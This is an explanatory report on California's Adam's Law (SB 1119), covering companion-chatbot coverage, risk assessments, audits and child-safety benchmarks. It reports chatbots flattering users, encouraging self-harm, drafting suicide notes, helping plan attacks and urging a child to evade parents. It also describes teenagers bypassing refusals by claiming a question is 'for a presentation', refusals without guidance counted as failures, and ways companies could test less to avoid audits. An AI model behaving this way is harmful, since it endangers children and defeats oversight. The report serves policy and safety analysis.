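# Independent child safety audits and risk assessments under California's Adam's Law (SB 1119)

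## Companion chatbots and the law that now governs their use by children

Adam's Law (SB 1119) is a California statute on the safety of children who talk with companion chatbots, AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. The law defines a child as anyone under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) counts 13 new laws on children's online safety in the same package. Companies that offer these chatbots to children must study the risks before release and build in many protections. Larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to check that they comply.

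An operator (the statute's word for whoever makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California) must complete a risk assessment before each release of a new or substantially modified chatbot. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before launch if the chatbot launches later, and further audits follow every two years. Earlier versions of the bill included annual duties, and some summaries still repeat them. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a bill tracker's page with the full final text, wrongly describes a yearly risk assessment in its opening summary. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of its obligations begin on July 1 of that year.

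### What counts as a companion chatbot

Adam's Law takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, a 2025 California law. As worded in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system that people address in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition lists two signs of that capability, human-like features and the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

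Some products are clearly companion chatbots. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in June, names Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, whose makers market customizable personas as friends, romantic partners, mentors or therapists. ChatGPT is a harder case because OpenAI offers it for a wide range of tasks and most people use it for writing and practical advice. The analysis still treats general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as possible companion chatbots. Many of these systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter the user. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has announced that ChatGPT can "act like a friend".

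Whether the law covers a system depends on what the system is "capable" of doing, not on its maker's purpose. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a commentary from the law firm ZwillGen, conclude that the statute will probably cover "some general purpose chatbots", namely those that can recall a user's past interactions and meet social needs when prompted. An earlier ZwillGen note on SB 243 went further and presumed that the definition aims at most general-purpose language models on the market. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, is less certain, because people may disagree about when repeated exchanges amount to a "sustained" relationship, which leaves companies unsure whether their own products are covered.

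Three exclusions narrow the definition:

- Bots that people use only for customer service, business operations, technical assistance and similar work.
- Video-game bots that keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
- Stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to draw an emotional response.

Because of the word "only" in the first of these, a general assistant that helps with homework but will also talk a lonely 15-year-old through a breakup probably does not qualify for it.

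In a 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, roughly half of teens said they had used companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily. The committee's analysis also quotes research on what users get from them, such as comfort, constant availability and conversation without fear of judgment. The committee's main worry is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter users. Developers tune chatbots on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so training makes chatbots more agreeable. In a Stanford study cited in the analysis, AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often on average than human answers did. Users also came to trust the sycophantic systems more, so companies that want people to keep coming back have little commercial reason to remove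 the trait.

### Adam Raine and SB 243

The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. By his family's account, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to Tech Justice Law Project's press release on the suit, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the parents allege that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" Adam's suicide planning and discouraged him from turning to his family for help.

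OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Metz reported for Bloomberg. After the family sued, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and receive an alert if the company's system finds signs of distress.

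In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that the Raine case and 11 others against OpenAI be coordinated, over Matthew Raine's opposition. The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers how the courts will manage the suits and does not decide who was at fault. Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's three legislative authors, states as fact that Adam's death came "after coaching by ChatGPT", which the family alleges and OpenAI disputes.

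California already had a companion chatbot law, SB 243, also by Senator Padilla, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires operators to tell users they are dealing with a machine if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Operators must also maintain and publish a protocol that keeps the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and refers users in danger to crisis services. Adam's Law leaves both rules in force for adults and children.

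SB 1119 deletes the part of SB 243 that covers users whom the operator *knows* to be minors, as the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) confirms. That part required the operator to tell the minor that the chatbot was an AI, remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. The knowledge requirement was its weak point, because an operator that never asked about age could remain unaware that a user was a minor. Drafts of SB 243 had also called for regular audits by an independent third party, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

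The three old rules appear to lapse on January 1, 2027, because Adam's Law sets no later date for deleting them. The replacement protections start on July 1, so on the face of the text, California will have no break-reminder rule for half a year.

### What the law requires

Most of the new duties bind only operators that let children use their chatbots. An auditor's job is to check whether an operator has met them, so they are also the subject matter of the audit. In the final text on GovBuddy, the main ones are these:

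- Operators must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. For apps, as Eichen and Leong explain, the age will mostly arrive as a signal from the operating system or app store that places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A visitor who comes through a web browser may bring no such signal, and the state's proposed rules for that situation do not accept a user's own declaration of age.
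- Operators need a written crisis protocol that refers a child to a hotline or text line in good time. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that would itself put the child in serious danger) or give the child a direct way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent.
- By default, a child's account has no persistent memory of past conversations and no push notifications. Sessions stop at one hour, and total use of the operator's companion chatbots stops at two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and without a linked parent account nobody can.
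- Operators must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from 14 kinds of behavior toward a child. Among them are encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, sexual content, simulated romantic interest, claims to be human or conscious, unlicensed diagnosis or therapy, excessive flattery, and discouraging the child from confiding in a suitable adult.
- Operators may not sell a child's personal information or use what a child reveals in conversation to target advertising. They may show labeled, age-appropriate ads that rest on limited information such as the child's age, rough location, or an interest in a product that came up in the session.

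Operators must also publish a child safety policy, give outsiders a way to report incidents, and test every two years whether real children and parents can find and use the safety controls.

Some of these duties will be easier to check than others. An auditor can establish in an afternoon whether notifications are off and whether a session ends after 60 minutes. Flattery is harder to check because the law targets praise "that is disproportionate to the context", and two careful people could disagree about the same transcript. The operator's duty is also to take reasonable measures against such praise, so a single gushing reply does not by itself put it in breach, and an auditor would have to judge whether the measures were reasonable.

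### Covered harm

The assessment and much of the audit center on "covered harms", which are four kinds of harm caused by a child's use of a companion chatbot. A December 2025 letter from 42 state attorneys general to AI companies, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection excerpts at length, contains real reports of some of these harms.

The first kind is reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm. In one report in the letter, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. If the child became ill as a result, the harm would be physical. An example of financial harm would be a child spending a month's savings on in-app purchases because the chatbot made buying them a condition of staying friends.

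The second is psychological or emotional harm, which must be severe, reasonably foreseeable, and harm "to a reasonable child". The attorneys general reported chatbots telling children that they had no friends, or that the guests at their birthday party had come only to mock them. Lasting distress from such messages could qualify. The reasonable-child test seems to exclude distress that only an unusually fragile child would suffer, even though fragile children are probably the ones most at risk. Physical harm has no such limit, so a vulnerable teenager's self-harm counts if it was reasonably foreseeable, even if a less vulnerable teenager would not have self-harmed.

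The letter's list has no clear example of the remaining two kinds, so these examples are hypothetical. A "highly offensive" intrusion on legally protected privacy might occur if a chatbot got a child to describe abuse at home and the operator passed that account to a data broker. Unlawful discrimination might occur if a chatbot gave a child worse help because of the child's race or disability, in a setting where civil rights law forbids it.

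The statute calls a reasonably foreseeable risk of any of these harms a "child safety risk". When a risk assessment identifies one, the operator must take reasonable steps to reduce it and document those steps.

### Evaluations, risk assessments and audits

Under Adam's Law, these three words refer to different work by different people, though people often use them interchangeably. Suppose a company is about to release a new version of a chatbot that teenagers use.

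An evaluation is a test of what a chatbot says, though the statute uses the word without defining it. For example, a company's testers might write several hundred messages like those a distressed 14-year-old would send, run them through the chatbot, and count the replies that steer the child away from talking to an adult. Some evaluations use public benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that any developer can run, and others use a company's own tests.

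The risk assessment is the company's own documented study of how its chatbot could harm children. For each covered harm, it summarizes the evaluation results and describes the methods at a high level. If 30 of the several hundred replies were bad, the company would report that result in the assessment, then decide what to change and record the changes. The company must do all of this before the new version reaches users in California.

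The statute defines a child safety audit as an independent third party's assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that compliance requires. Internal controls are the policies, procedures and assigned responsibilities a company uses to make sure it complies. In this example, the auditor would want to know whether the company has a rule against releasing a version before its assessment is finished, which senior person answers for that rule, whether staff followed it this time, and what testing they did of the fix for those 30 replies. The auditor's report must cover that testing, but the statute does not expressly require the auditor to put new questions to the chatbot. A company could therefore do well in an audit if its measures were reasonable and its staff carried them out, even if its chatbot still occasionally gave a child a bad answer, while a company whose chatbot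 gave fewer bad answers could do badly if it kept no records.

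## Which operators are covered, and by when

A company must assess the risks of its companion chatbot only if it lets children use it, and until 2032 it needs an outside audit only if it is also large. As Tobey, Carr and Atleson note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026), an overview by three lawyers at DLA Piper, no other US law imposes both duties on companion chatbots. Four questions, taken in order, settle what a particular company owes:

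1. Can the product meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so that it counts as a companion chatbot?
2. Is the organization a college or an employer that offers the chatbot only for study or work?
3. Does the operator allow users under 18, once it has determined how old they are?
4. Did the operator have gross revenue of at least $500 million in the previous calendar year?

A company that answers yes, no, yes and yes to the four questions must complete both risk assessments and audits. If only the last answer changes to no, it must still complete risk assessments but does not need an audit before 2032.

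### Colleges and employers

Some general-purpose assistants probably count as companion chatbots, so a university or a supermarket chain could become an operator without meaning to offer companionship. The statute exempts a college or university that makes the chatbot available only for use in educational settings, and any organization that makes one available only to its employees, contractors or other personnel for work. The law therefore does not protect children who use these exempt chatbots, such as a 17-year-old using a university's tutoring assistant or a 16-year-old using a supermarket's staff assistant during a summer job.

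This exemption covers only postsecondary institutions, so high schools do not qualify for it. Neither exemption seems to cover the company that supplies the chatbot if that company also offers it to the public.

### Operators that bar children

For most of the law, section 21810.5(j) of the final text on GovBuddy limits "operator" to one "who allows child users once age has been determined". A company of any size that keeps out everyone under 18 therefore does not have to complete a risk assessment or undergo an audit. Eichen and Leong explain that it must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. The penalties section also still applies, so a public prosecutor can sue a company that neglects these two duties.

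An age limit in the terms of service is unlikely to be enough. When an app receives an age signal, the law treats its developer as knowing the user's age range. A company that admits someone whose signal falls in the 13-to-15 bracket will have trouble arguing that it excludes children. Without a usable signal, the company must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The attorney general's proposed regulations, due to be final by the end of 2026, would accept facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a clause in the terms of service.

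The cutoff is 18, so a company that bars only children under 13 still admits children. Coverage is less clear for operators that choose not to determine ages and instead give every user the protections meant for children, but they probably owe an assessment and an audit too. The protections they must apply come mostly from a list for operators that permit child users, and a company that checks nobody's age is plainly permitting them. Such a company might still claim that it owes neither because, read literally, it never reaches the point at which "age has been determined".

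### The $500 million threshold

The revenue threshold applies only to audits, and it ends on January 1, 2032. An Illinois AI law with an audit duty uses the same figure. Companies below the threshold have the same other duties as those above it. A startup with $5 million in revenue that admits teenagers must assess the risks of each new or substantially modified chatbot from July 1, 2027, and it needs the same default settings and crisis protocol as Google.

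Whether an audit is due depends on the operator's total gross revenue, including revenue from outside California and from products other than chatbots. Google's advertising income counts even if Gemini earns nothing from Californian children. The statute has no rule for corporate groups, so it is unclear whether a small subsidiary that runs a chatbot must include its parent's revenue. It probably does not matter who supplies the underlying model. If a 20-person startup builds a companion app on a model rented from OpenAI, the startup makes the chatbot available to users, so its own revenue determines whether an audit is due.

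Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a company can move in and out of the audit duty. For example, an operator that takes in $450 million in 2028 and $600 million in 2029 is exempt throughout 2029. The duty applies to it on January 1, 2030, a year after the section's first deadline, and the statute provides no grace period. Every smaller operator that admits children will face the same problem on January 1, 2032, so a cautious one would finish its first audit by that day.

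### What six companies owe

OpenAI is clearly covered if ChatGPT is a companion chatbot. ChatGPT admits users from the age of 13, and OpenAI told investors it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At that rate, OpenAI passes the revenue threshold in under five days. Google and Meta each take in well over $100 billion a year, and both offer chatbots to teenagers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes Google's stricter content rules for teenage Gemini users and Meta's parental controls for the chatbots on Facebook and Instagram.

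Anthropic is also far above the threshold, but it does not allow anyone under 18 to use its chatbot, Claude. If Claude is a companion chatbot, Anthropic still has to determine its users' ages and publish how it does so. Anthropic took part in the talks over the bill, as did OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, slightly overstates the outcome by writing that Anthropic "was able to negotiate out of having to abide by the bill" because of its age limit.

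Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from its chatbots, after several lawsuits, including one over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. Replika's terms also limit it to adults. Both companies are private and do not publish accounts, so their revenue can only be estimated. Character.AI's was probably in the tens of millions of dollars in 2025. An app that charged $10 a month would need more than four million subscribers all year to reach $500 million.

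The table assumes that each product meets the definition and that each company keeps its current age policy and enforces it.

| Company | Allows under-18s? | At least $500 million in revenue? | Owes risk assessments? | Owes an audit by January 1, 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | No | No |
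| Character.AI | No | Almost certainly not | No | No |
| Replika | No | Almost certainly not | No | No |

### Specialist companion apps

Specialist companion apps prompted much of the concern behind the law, but the audit requirement probably won't cover most of them. Character.AI and Replika fall outside it for two separate reasons, their age limits and their size. If Character.AI readmitted teenagers, it would have to carry out risk assessments, but at its present size it would not need an audit until 2032. The same would apply to a new app aimed at 15-year-olds.

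Legislators added the threshold late. The version that the Assembly committee analyzed for its July 1 hearing would have required audits for operators of any size. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected that audits and yearly risk assessments would impose disproportionate costs on young companies. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CA SB1119* (2026), lists later amendments on August 17 and 28, and the threshold was in the bill when the legislature gave final approval on August 31.

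The main argument for focusing audits on the largest companies is cost. A ten-person company would spend a far larger share of its income on an audit than Google would, and by one estimate more than 100 companion apps are in use worldwide. The largest companies also reach the most children, so auditing a few of them could cover a large share of children's conversations with chatbots. The committee listed eight incidents of self-harm or violence in which a chatbot allegedly played a part. Six involved ChatGPT and two involved Character.AI.

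That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT has an enormous number of users and the list gives no rate of harm per user. Several of the people involved were also adults. Revenue is a poor measure of danger to children too, because a free app can have a million teenage users and earn almost nothing. The maker of a specialist app has more to lose by discouraging attachment, because companionship is its whole product. A small company is also less likely to have safety staff who would notice a problem unprompted. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged independent audits on smaller companies such as Chai AI, Nomi AI and Luka, the maker of Replika, as well as on Google and Meta.

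The legislature gave small companies three extra years before audits are required rather than a permanent exemption, which makes the threshold easier to defend. Auditors can use that time to gain experience with clients that can afford them. During those years, though, small operators assess the risks their apps pose to children, and no outsider has to check their work.

### The timetable

The main dates in the final text are these:

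| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The law takes effect, including the duty to determine users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children. |
| July 1, 2027 | Operators that admit children owe a risk assessment before each new or substantially modified release. The protections for children also start. |
| January 1, 2028 | Operators must have tested whether children and parents can find and use the safety controls. The attorney general must have a public channel for complaints. |
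| January 1, 2029 | First audits are due for chatbots already on the market, if the operator is above the threshold. |
| January 1, 2032 | The threshold ends, and smaller operators that admit children come under the audit duty. |

The two years between regular audits run from when the operator has the first one performed, so a company that finishes its first audit early also has earlier deadlines for later ones. Between regular audits, the operator must have an extra audit performed before it releases a substantial modification for which its risk assessment "shows an increased child safety risk".

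Three invented chatbots show how these rules work. Their operators all admit teenagers and stay above $500 million in revenue.

An operator whose chatbot is already on sale today does not have to complete a risk assessment by July 1, 2027 if it leaves the chatbot unchanged, because the law requires one only before a new or substantially modified release. But companies update their chatbots often. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) suggests that a new model, a memory upgrade or an adjustment that makes the bot warmer could each count as a substantial modification.

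Suppose the company switches to a new model on February 1, 2028. It must finish a risk assessment before then. It does not yet need an audit, even if the assessment shows a higher risk, because the rule on extra audits applies only after a first audit. That first audit is due by January 1, 2029. If the auditor finishes on November 15, 2028, the next two are due by November 15 of 2030 and 2032. The statute gives companies a small reason not to start early, because a company that waited for the deadline would have until January 1, 2031 for its second audit and would stay free of the extra-audit rule for longer.

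An operator that launches a chatbot on June 15, 2029 needs both a risk assessment and an audit before that day. If the auditor finishes on May 15, 2029, the next audit is due by May 15, 2031. Because no child will have used the chatbot outside testing, the auditor will rely largely on policies, staffing and test results, with little record of how staff handled real incidents.

For example, a chatbot first audited on December 1, 2028 is due for its next regular audit by December 1, 2030. Its operator wants to turn on long-term memory by default for 16- and 17-year-olds on March 1, 2030, which the law allows if the operator has effective guardrails. In its risk assessment, the operator concludes that memory will make some teenagers more dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot therefore needs an audit before March 1, nine months earlier than its regular deadline.

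The statute is unclear on whether this extra audit restarts the two-year cycle. If it does, the next audit is due around March 2032. Otherwise, the operator needs another by December 1, 2030, which is the safer date to plan for.

The operator's own assessment also determines whether the extra audit happens. If the company had concluded that its guardrails canceled out the added risk, it could have released the update in March and waited for the December audit. Because a finding of higher risk adds expense and delay, the company has a reason to avoid one. The order of the statutory steps counts against offsetting risk with guardrails in this way, since an operator must mitigate any risk "identified in the risk assessment", which suggests that assessment comes before mitigation. But a company could build the guardrails first and then assess the finished product.

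### When a chatbot first becomes "publicly available"

The June 2029 example assumes that each chatbot has its own deadline. The first audit is due by the later of January 1, 2029, and the day the operator "first makes a companion chatbot publicly available". That phrase could refer to each chatbot or only to the first one the operator ever offered. OpenAI released its first chatbot years ago, so under the second reading, a new one it launched in June 2029 could go unaudited until the next regular audit, and only an operator new to the market would need an audit before launch.

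Treating each chatbot separately fits the rest of the section better. The section describes the audits due every two years as audits "of a companion chatbot". It also allows one audit to cover several comparable chatbots, which operators would have little need for if each operator had only a single deadline.

An audit is due before a chatbot is "publicly available", but a risk assessment is due before it is available "to users in the state", which does not require a public release. If a company invited 500 Californian teenagers to try an unreleased chatbot, it would need an assessment first but perhaps no audit. A company that replaces the model behind an existing app could describe the result as either a new chatbot or an update. Most will presumably call it an update, because an update needs an audit only if the risk goes up, while a new chatbot needs one before release.

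### One audit for comparable chatbots

An operator may cover a set of comparable chatbots with a single audit or risk assessment. Platforms where users create their own characters nearly need this option, since each character might otherwise require its own audit. The statute does not define "comparable". Meta could probably group versions of one assistant that run on Facebook and Instagram with the same safety settings. A homework tutor and a role-play character would be harder to group, even if one company runs both on the same model, because children would use them differently and face different risks. The company could still argue that the two are comparable because an audit examines internal controls and one team applies the same controls to both.

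Grouping probably would not exempt the chatbot launched in June 2029 from a separate audit, even if its operator had a comparable chatbot audited in November 2028 and argued that both belong to the same set. An auditor's report must describe the measures the operator took against risks to children and the tests of whether they worked, and an auditor in 2028 could hardly have done that for a chatbot launched seven months later.

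## The risk assessment before release

The duties to assess and reduce risks before release take up a few short paragraphs in Section 21812(a) of Adam's Law. They leave the company a lot of freedom over how it tests and set no score that the chatbot has to reach.

### What the assessment must contain

The assessment covers the "design, configuration, and operation" of the chatbot as they affect children, which is more than the language model underneath. A startup that rents its model from OpenAI also has to consider its own persona instructions, filters and settings, so it can't simply copy out a score that somebody else measured on the bare model. Under the final text on GovBuddy, the operator must do six things before release:

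1. Summarize the results of any evaluation of each covered harm.
2. Describe, at a high level, how it evaluated those harms.
3. Cite the public benchmarks and research that it consulted in developing its evaluations.
4. Describe any evaluations that do not rely on public benchmarks or, if it used only public ones, justify that choice.
5. Describe any child safety organization, expert or researcher that it consulted in developing new methods.
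6. Take measures that reasonably mitigate each child safety risk in the assessment, and document them.

The section does not expressly require a company to test for each of the four harms. Because of the word "any" in the first item, a company that has never tested its chatbot for discrimination could argue that it has no results to summarize. That reading fits badly with the statute's description of the assessment as "comprehensive" and with the fourth item, which implies that the company ran at least some public benchmarks. The company also does not have to consult anyone, and if it spoke to no child psychologist, it has nothing to describe under the fifth item.

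It makes sense to require companies to explain why they relied on public benchmarks alone, because a developer can train a model on the published questions, deliberately or by accident. The score will then overstate how well the model handles questions it has not seen. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) published 500 test prompts on child safety and withheld others to check for this later. The statute doesn't define a good justification. A two-person startup might cite lack of money, but Google could hardly do so. Public tests are at least inexpensive and quick to set up. KORA, a project that publishes child safety benchmarks, estimates that a developer can connect its free benchmark to an app in under an hour.

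The company does not have to estimate how likely each harm is or compare the risk across age groups. An earlier version of the bill required both, according to a California Legislature analysis. The company may reuse an assessment it made for another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar.

A company has to reduce only the risks "identified in the risk assessment", so a less thorough assessment leaves it with less to fix. Published research makes known risks harder to leave out. For example, once researchers have shown that teenagers can get around a refusal by claiming that a question is for a school presentation, a company that doesn't test for this will struggle to call its assessment comprehensive.

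### A release trigger compared with a yearly one

The number of assessments depends on how often the chatbot changes. Suppose a company switches to a new model in February, adds a voice mode in June and turns on long-term memory for older teenagers in October. If each change is a substantial modification, the company needs three assessments that year. Earlier versions of the bill would have required one assessment a year, which the company could have completed in January, before any of the changes. An operator that releases a chatbot in August 2027 and never changes it needs only one assessment, and an operator whose chatbot was on sale before July 2027 and never changes needs none.

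The best argument for tying assessments to releases is that child safety can get worse from one version to the next. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports KORA's scores for models from nine providers. OpenAI's score rose by nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 both scored lower than GPT-5.2. The score for xAI's Grok fell by roughly 11 points across three consecutive releases. A yearly assessment could easily miss a weak version that a company released in March and replaced in September.

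A yearly assessment requirement would have caught some risks that grow while the software stays the same. Teenagers share new ways to get around a chatbot's filters, and the services it recommends can close. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that Meta AI gave a simulated teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis hotline that had stopped working in 2023. But few large companies leave a chatbot unchanged for a year, so the release trigger will probably produce more assessments of the products that most children use than a yearly requirement would.

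The risk assessment's weak point is that the company has to judge whether an update "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance, and even very small edits can have that effect. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) put 500 questions that a child of 7 to 11 might ask to 13 models, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Without any hint of the user's age, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. With a one-sentence instruction that the user was a child of that age, every model scored above 3.8, with an average gain of 1.67 points. Herlin reports a similar effect on KORA's benchmark, where scores rose by an average of 26 points.

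Deleting such a sentence could presumably undo the gain just as quickly. An engineer might regard the deletion as routine cleanup, but under the statute it is a substantial modification if it materially changes the chatbot's performance. The company won't know whether it does until it has tested the chatbot.

### The finding that triggers an extra audit

A large operator that has had its first audit needs another before release if the assessment shows an increased risk, but the statute does not specify the baseline. The obvious baseline, the version children are using now, could miss a gradual increase. If a company releases five updates and each raises the risk by an amount too small to measure, no single assessment will show an increase. A comparison with the last audited version would detect the combined increase.

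SB 1119 is also unclear about what happens when one risk rises and another falls. A new model might handle suicidal messages better but flatter lonely teenagers more. The words "an increased child safety risk" suggest that a rise in one risk is enough, since the definition of a child safety risk refers to "a covered harm". A company would prefer to combine the risks and report that the chatbot had become safer overall.

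The extra audit gives a company a reason not to make its chatbot riskier. The company can avoid the audit by making sure that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which is presumably what the legislature wanted. It can also avoid the audit by testing less, since a small test rarely shows a clear increase in risk, or by changing its test questions with every version, which leaves no earlier result to compare with.

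Two checks limit this. At the next regular audit, the auditor can read the old assessments, although by then children may have used the new version for almost two years. Outsiders can also run public benchmarks on the product. If a chatbot's KORA score dropped by ten points after an update but the company's assessment showed no change, a prosecutor would have reason to ask why.

### Who sees the assessment

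The company does not have to publish the assessment or file it with any state agency. The public gets the child safety policy, which describes in general terms how the company designed the chatbot to prevent covered harms and does not have to include test results.

An auditor may see all the documentation the audit reasonably requires, and the operator must keep that documentation while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward. Both rules are in the audit section, so they do not bind operators below the revenue threshold until 2032. Until then, those operators have no stated period for keeping their risk assessments.

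Keeping the assessment private may lead staff to write more candidly, since journalists and competitors won't read it, and may make the duty easier to defend against free-speech objections. But it also prevents researchers from comparing one company's findings with another's. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymized usage data, because only the companies can currently see what children ask and how their reliance on a chatbot develops. Adam's Law does not give researchers access to this data.

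### Tests of physical harm

Outside research published since 2025 shows what an assessment could be based on. The earliest benchmarks mainly checked whether models refuse. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) gave six models unsafe or inappropriate questions from children and found that their performance varied substantially. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) tested eight well-known model families with separate material for children aged 7 to 12 and teenagers aged 13 to 17. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues object that its 200 prompts came from collections designed around adults.

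Refusal is often a poor answer to a child in distress, but researchers disagree on how to grade it. On CAREBench, a model that replies to every prompt with one sentence declining to help passes 99.9% of the time, because the benchmark tests only for answers that help too much. Arif and colleagues count a refusal without adequate guidance as a failure, and found this in 83.8% of answers about self-harm. Adam's Law lets the company choose which benchmark to cite, so the same cautious chatbot could look nearly perfect in an assessment that cited CAREBench and bad in one that cited the other benchmark.

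The best-known test of a single product is *Fake Friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: Bridget, who had suicidal thoughts; Sophie, who was fixated on losing weight; and Brad, who was curious about alcohol and drugs. Each had a list of 20 prompts. ChatGPT told Bridget how to cut herself "safely" within two minutes and wrote her suicide notes within 72 minutes. The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the developer programming interface and labeled the answers by hand, judging 638 of the 1,200 (53%) harmful. Of those, 297 also suggested a follow-up, such as a customized diet plan.

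That 53% is the failure rate on a list of dangerous requests, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary teenagers get harmful answers. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, and the researchers did not send the 1,200 requests through the teenagers' accounts. The chatbot also frequently gave useful information such as a crisis hotline, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The most durable finding is that the researchers easily got past refusals by claiming that a question was "for a presentation" or for a friend. The center published its core prompts, so any operator can run them on a new version before release.

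*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) found that companion chatbots responded far worse than general assistants to a teenager in crisis. One researcher played a teenager in three crises (suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use) with 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. Two pediatricians graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They rated 83.3% of the general assistants' responses appropriate, compared with 22.2% of the companions'. The general assistants referred the teenager to a specific resource in 73.3% of conversations, and the companions did so in 11.1%.

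The sample is small, with three conversations per chatbot, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is also a problem for the design of Adam's Law, because many of the apps that did worst are probably too small to need an audit before 2032. Nine of the 15 companions set a minimum age of 18 in their terms, and any that enforce it will not need an assessment either.

Chatbots handle explicit talk of suicide or violence better than hints. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a simulated girl with depression told ten therapy and companion bots that she planned to join her AI friends "in eternity". All ten reacted at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence, yet three supported her plan. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* and found the same weakness. They also found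 that studies relied heavily on single messages that researchers wrote without young people in mind. The newest models all get near-perfect scores on some existing suicide benchmarks, so a company that cited only those would learn almost nothing about whether its new version was better or worse than the old one.

Physical harm includes violence toward others, which self-harm tests don't cover. In a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten popular chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. ASIS International reports that eight of the ten helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses, and that Perplexity did so every time. Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

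### Tests of emotional harm and dependence

Emotional harm is harder to test because a single reply rarely causes it. Researchers usually look for replies that could deepen a child's dependence on the chatbot. In CAREBench, one child whose parents had taken away a phone because of a Replika companion asked the model to play a television character and never leave. Moonshot's Kimi K2 answered that the parents could not remove it from every device and told the child to memorize its web address.

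Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested seven leading models with the benchmark and reported overall failure rates between 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 58.0% for GPT-5.4. An operator could not simply use its own overall rate in an assessment, because only four of the 12 risk areas concern a child who is using the chatbot. The other eight concern people who use AI to exploit children, mostly through grooming, impersonation or extortion, and covered harms do not include harm from an adult's use of a chatbot. The separate figures for emotional dependency are more relevant. Claude Fable 5 failed 17% of those prompts, compared with 2.3% overall, and GPT-5.5 failed 44%.

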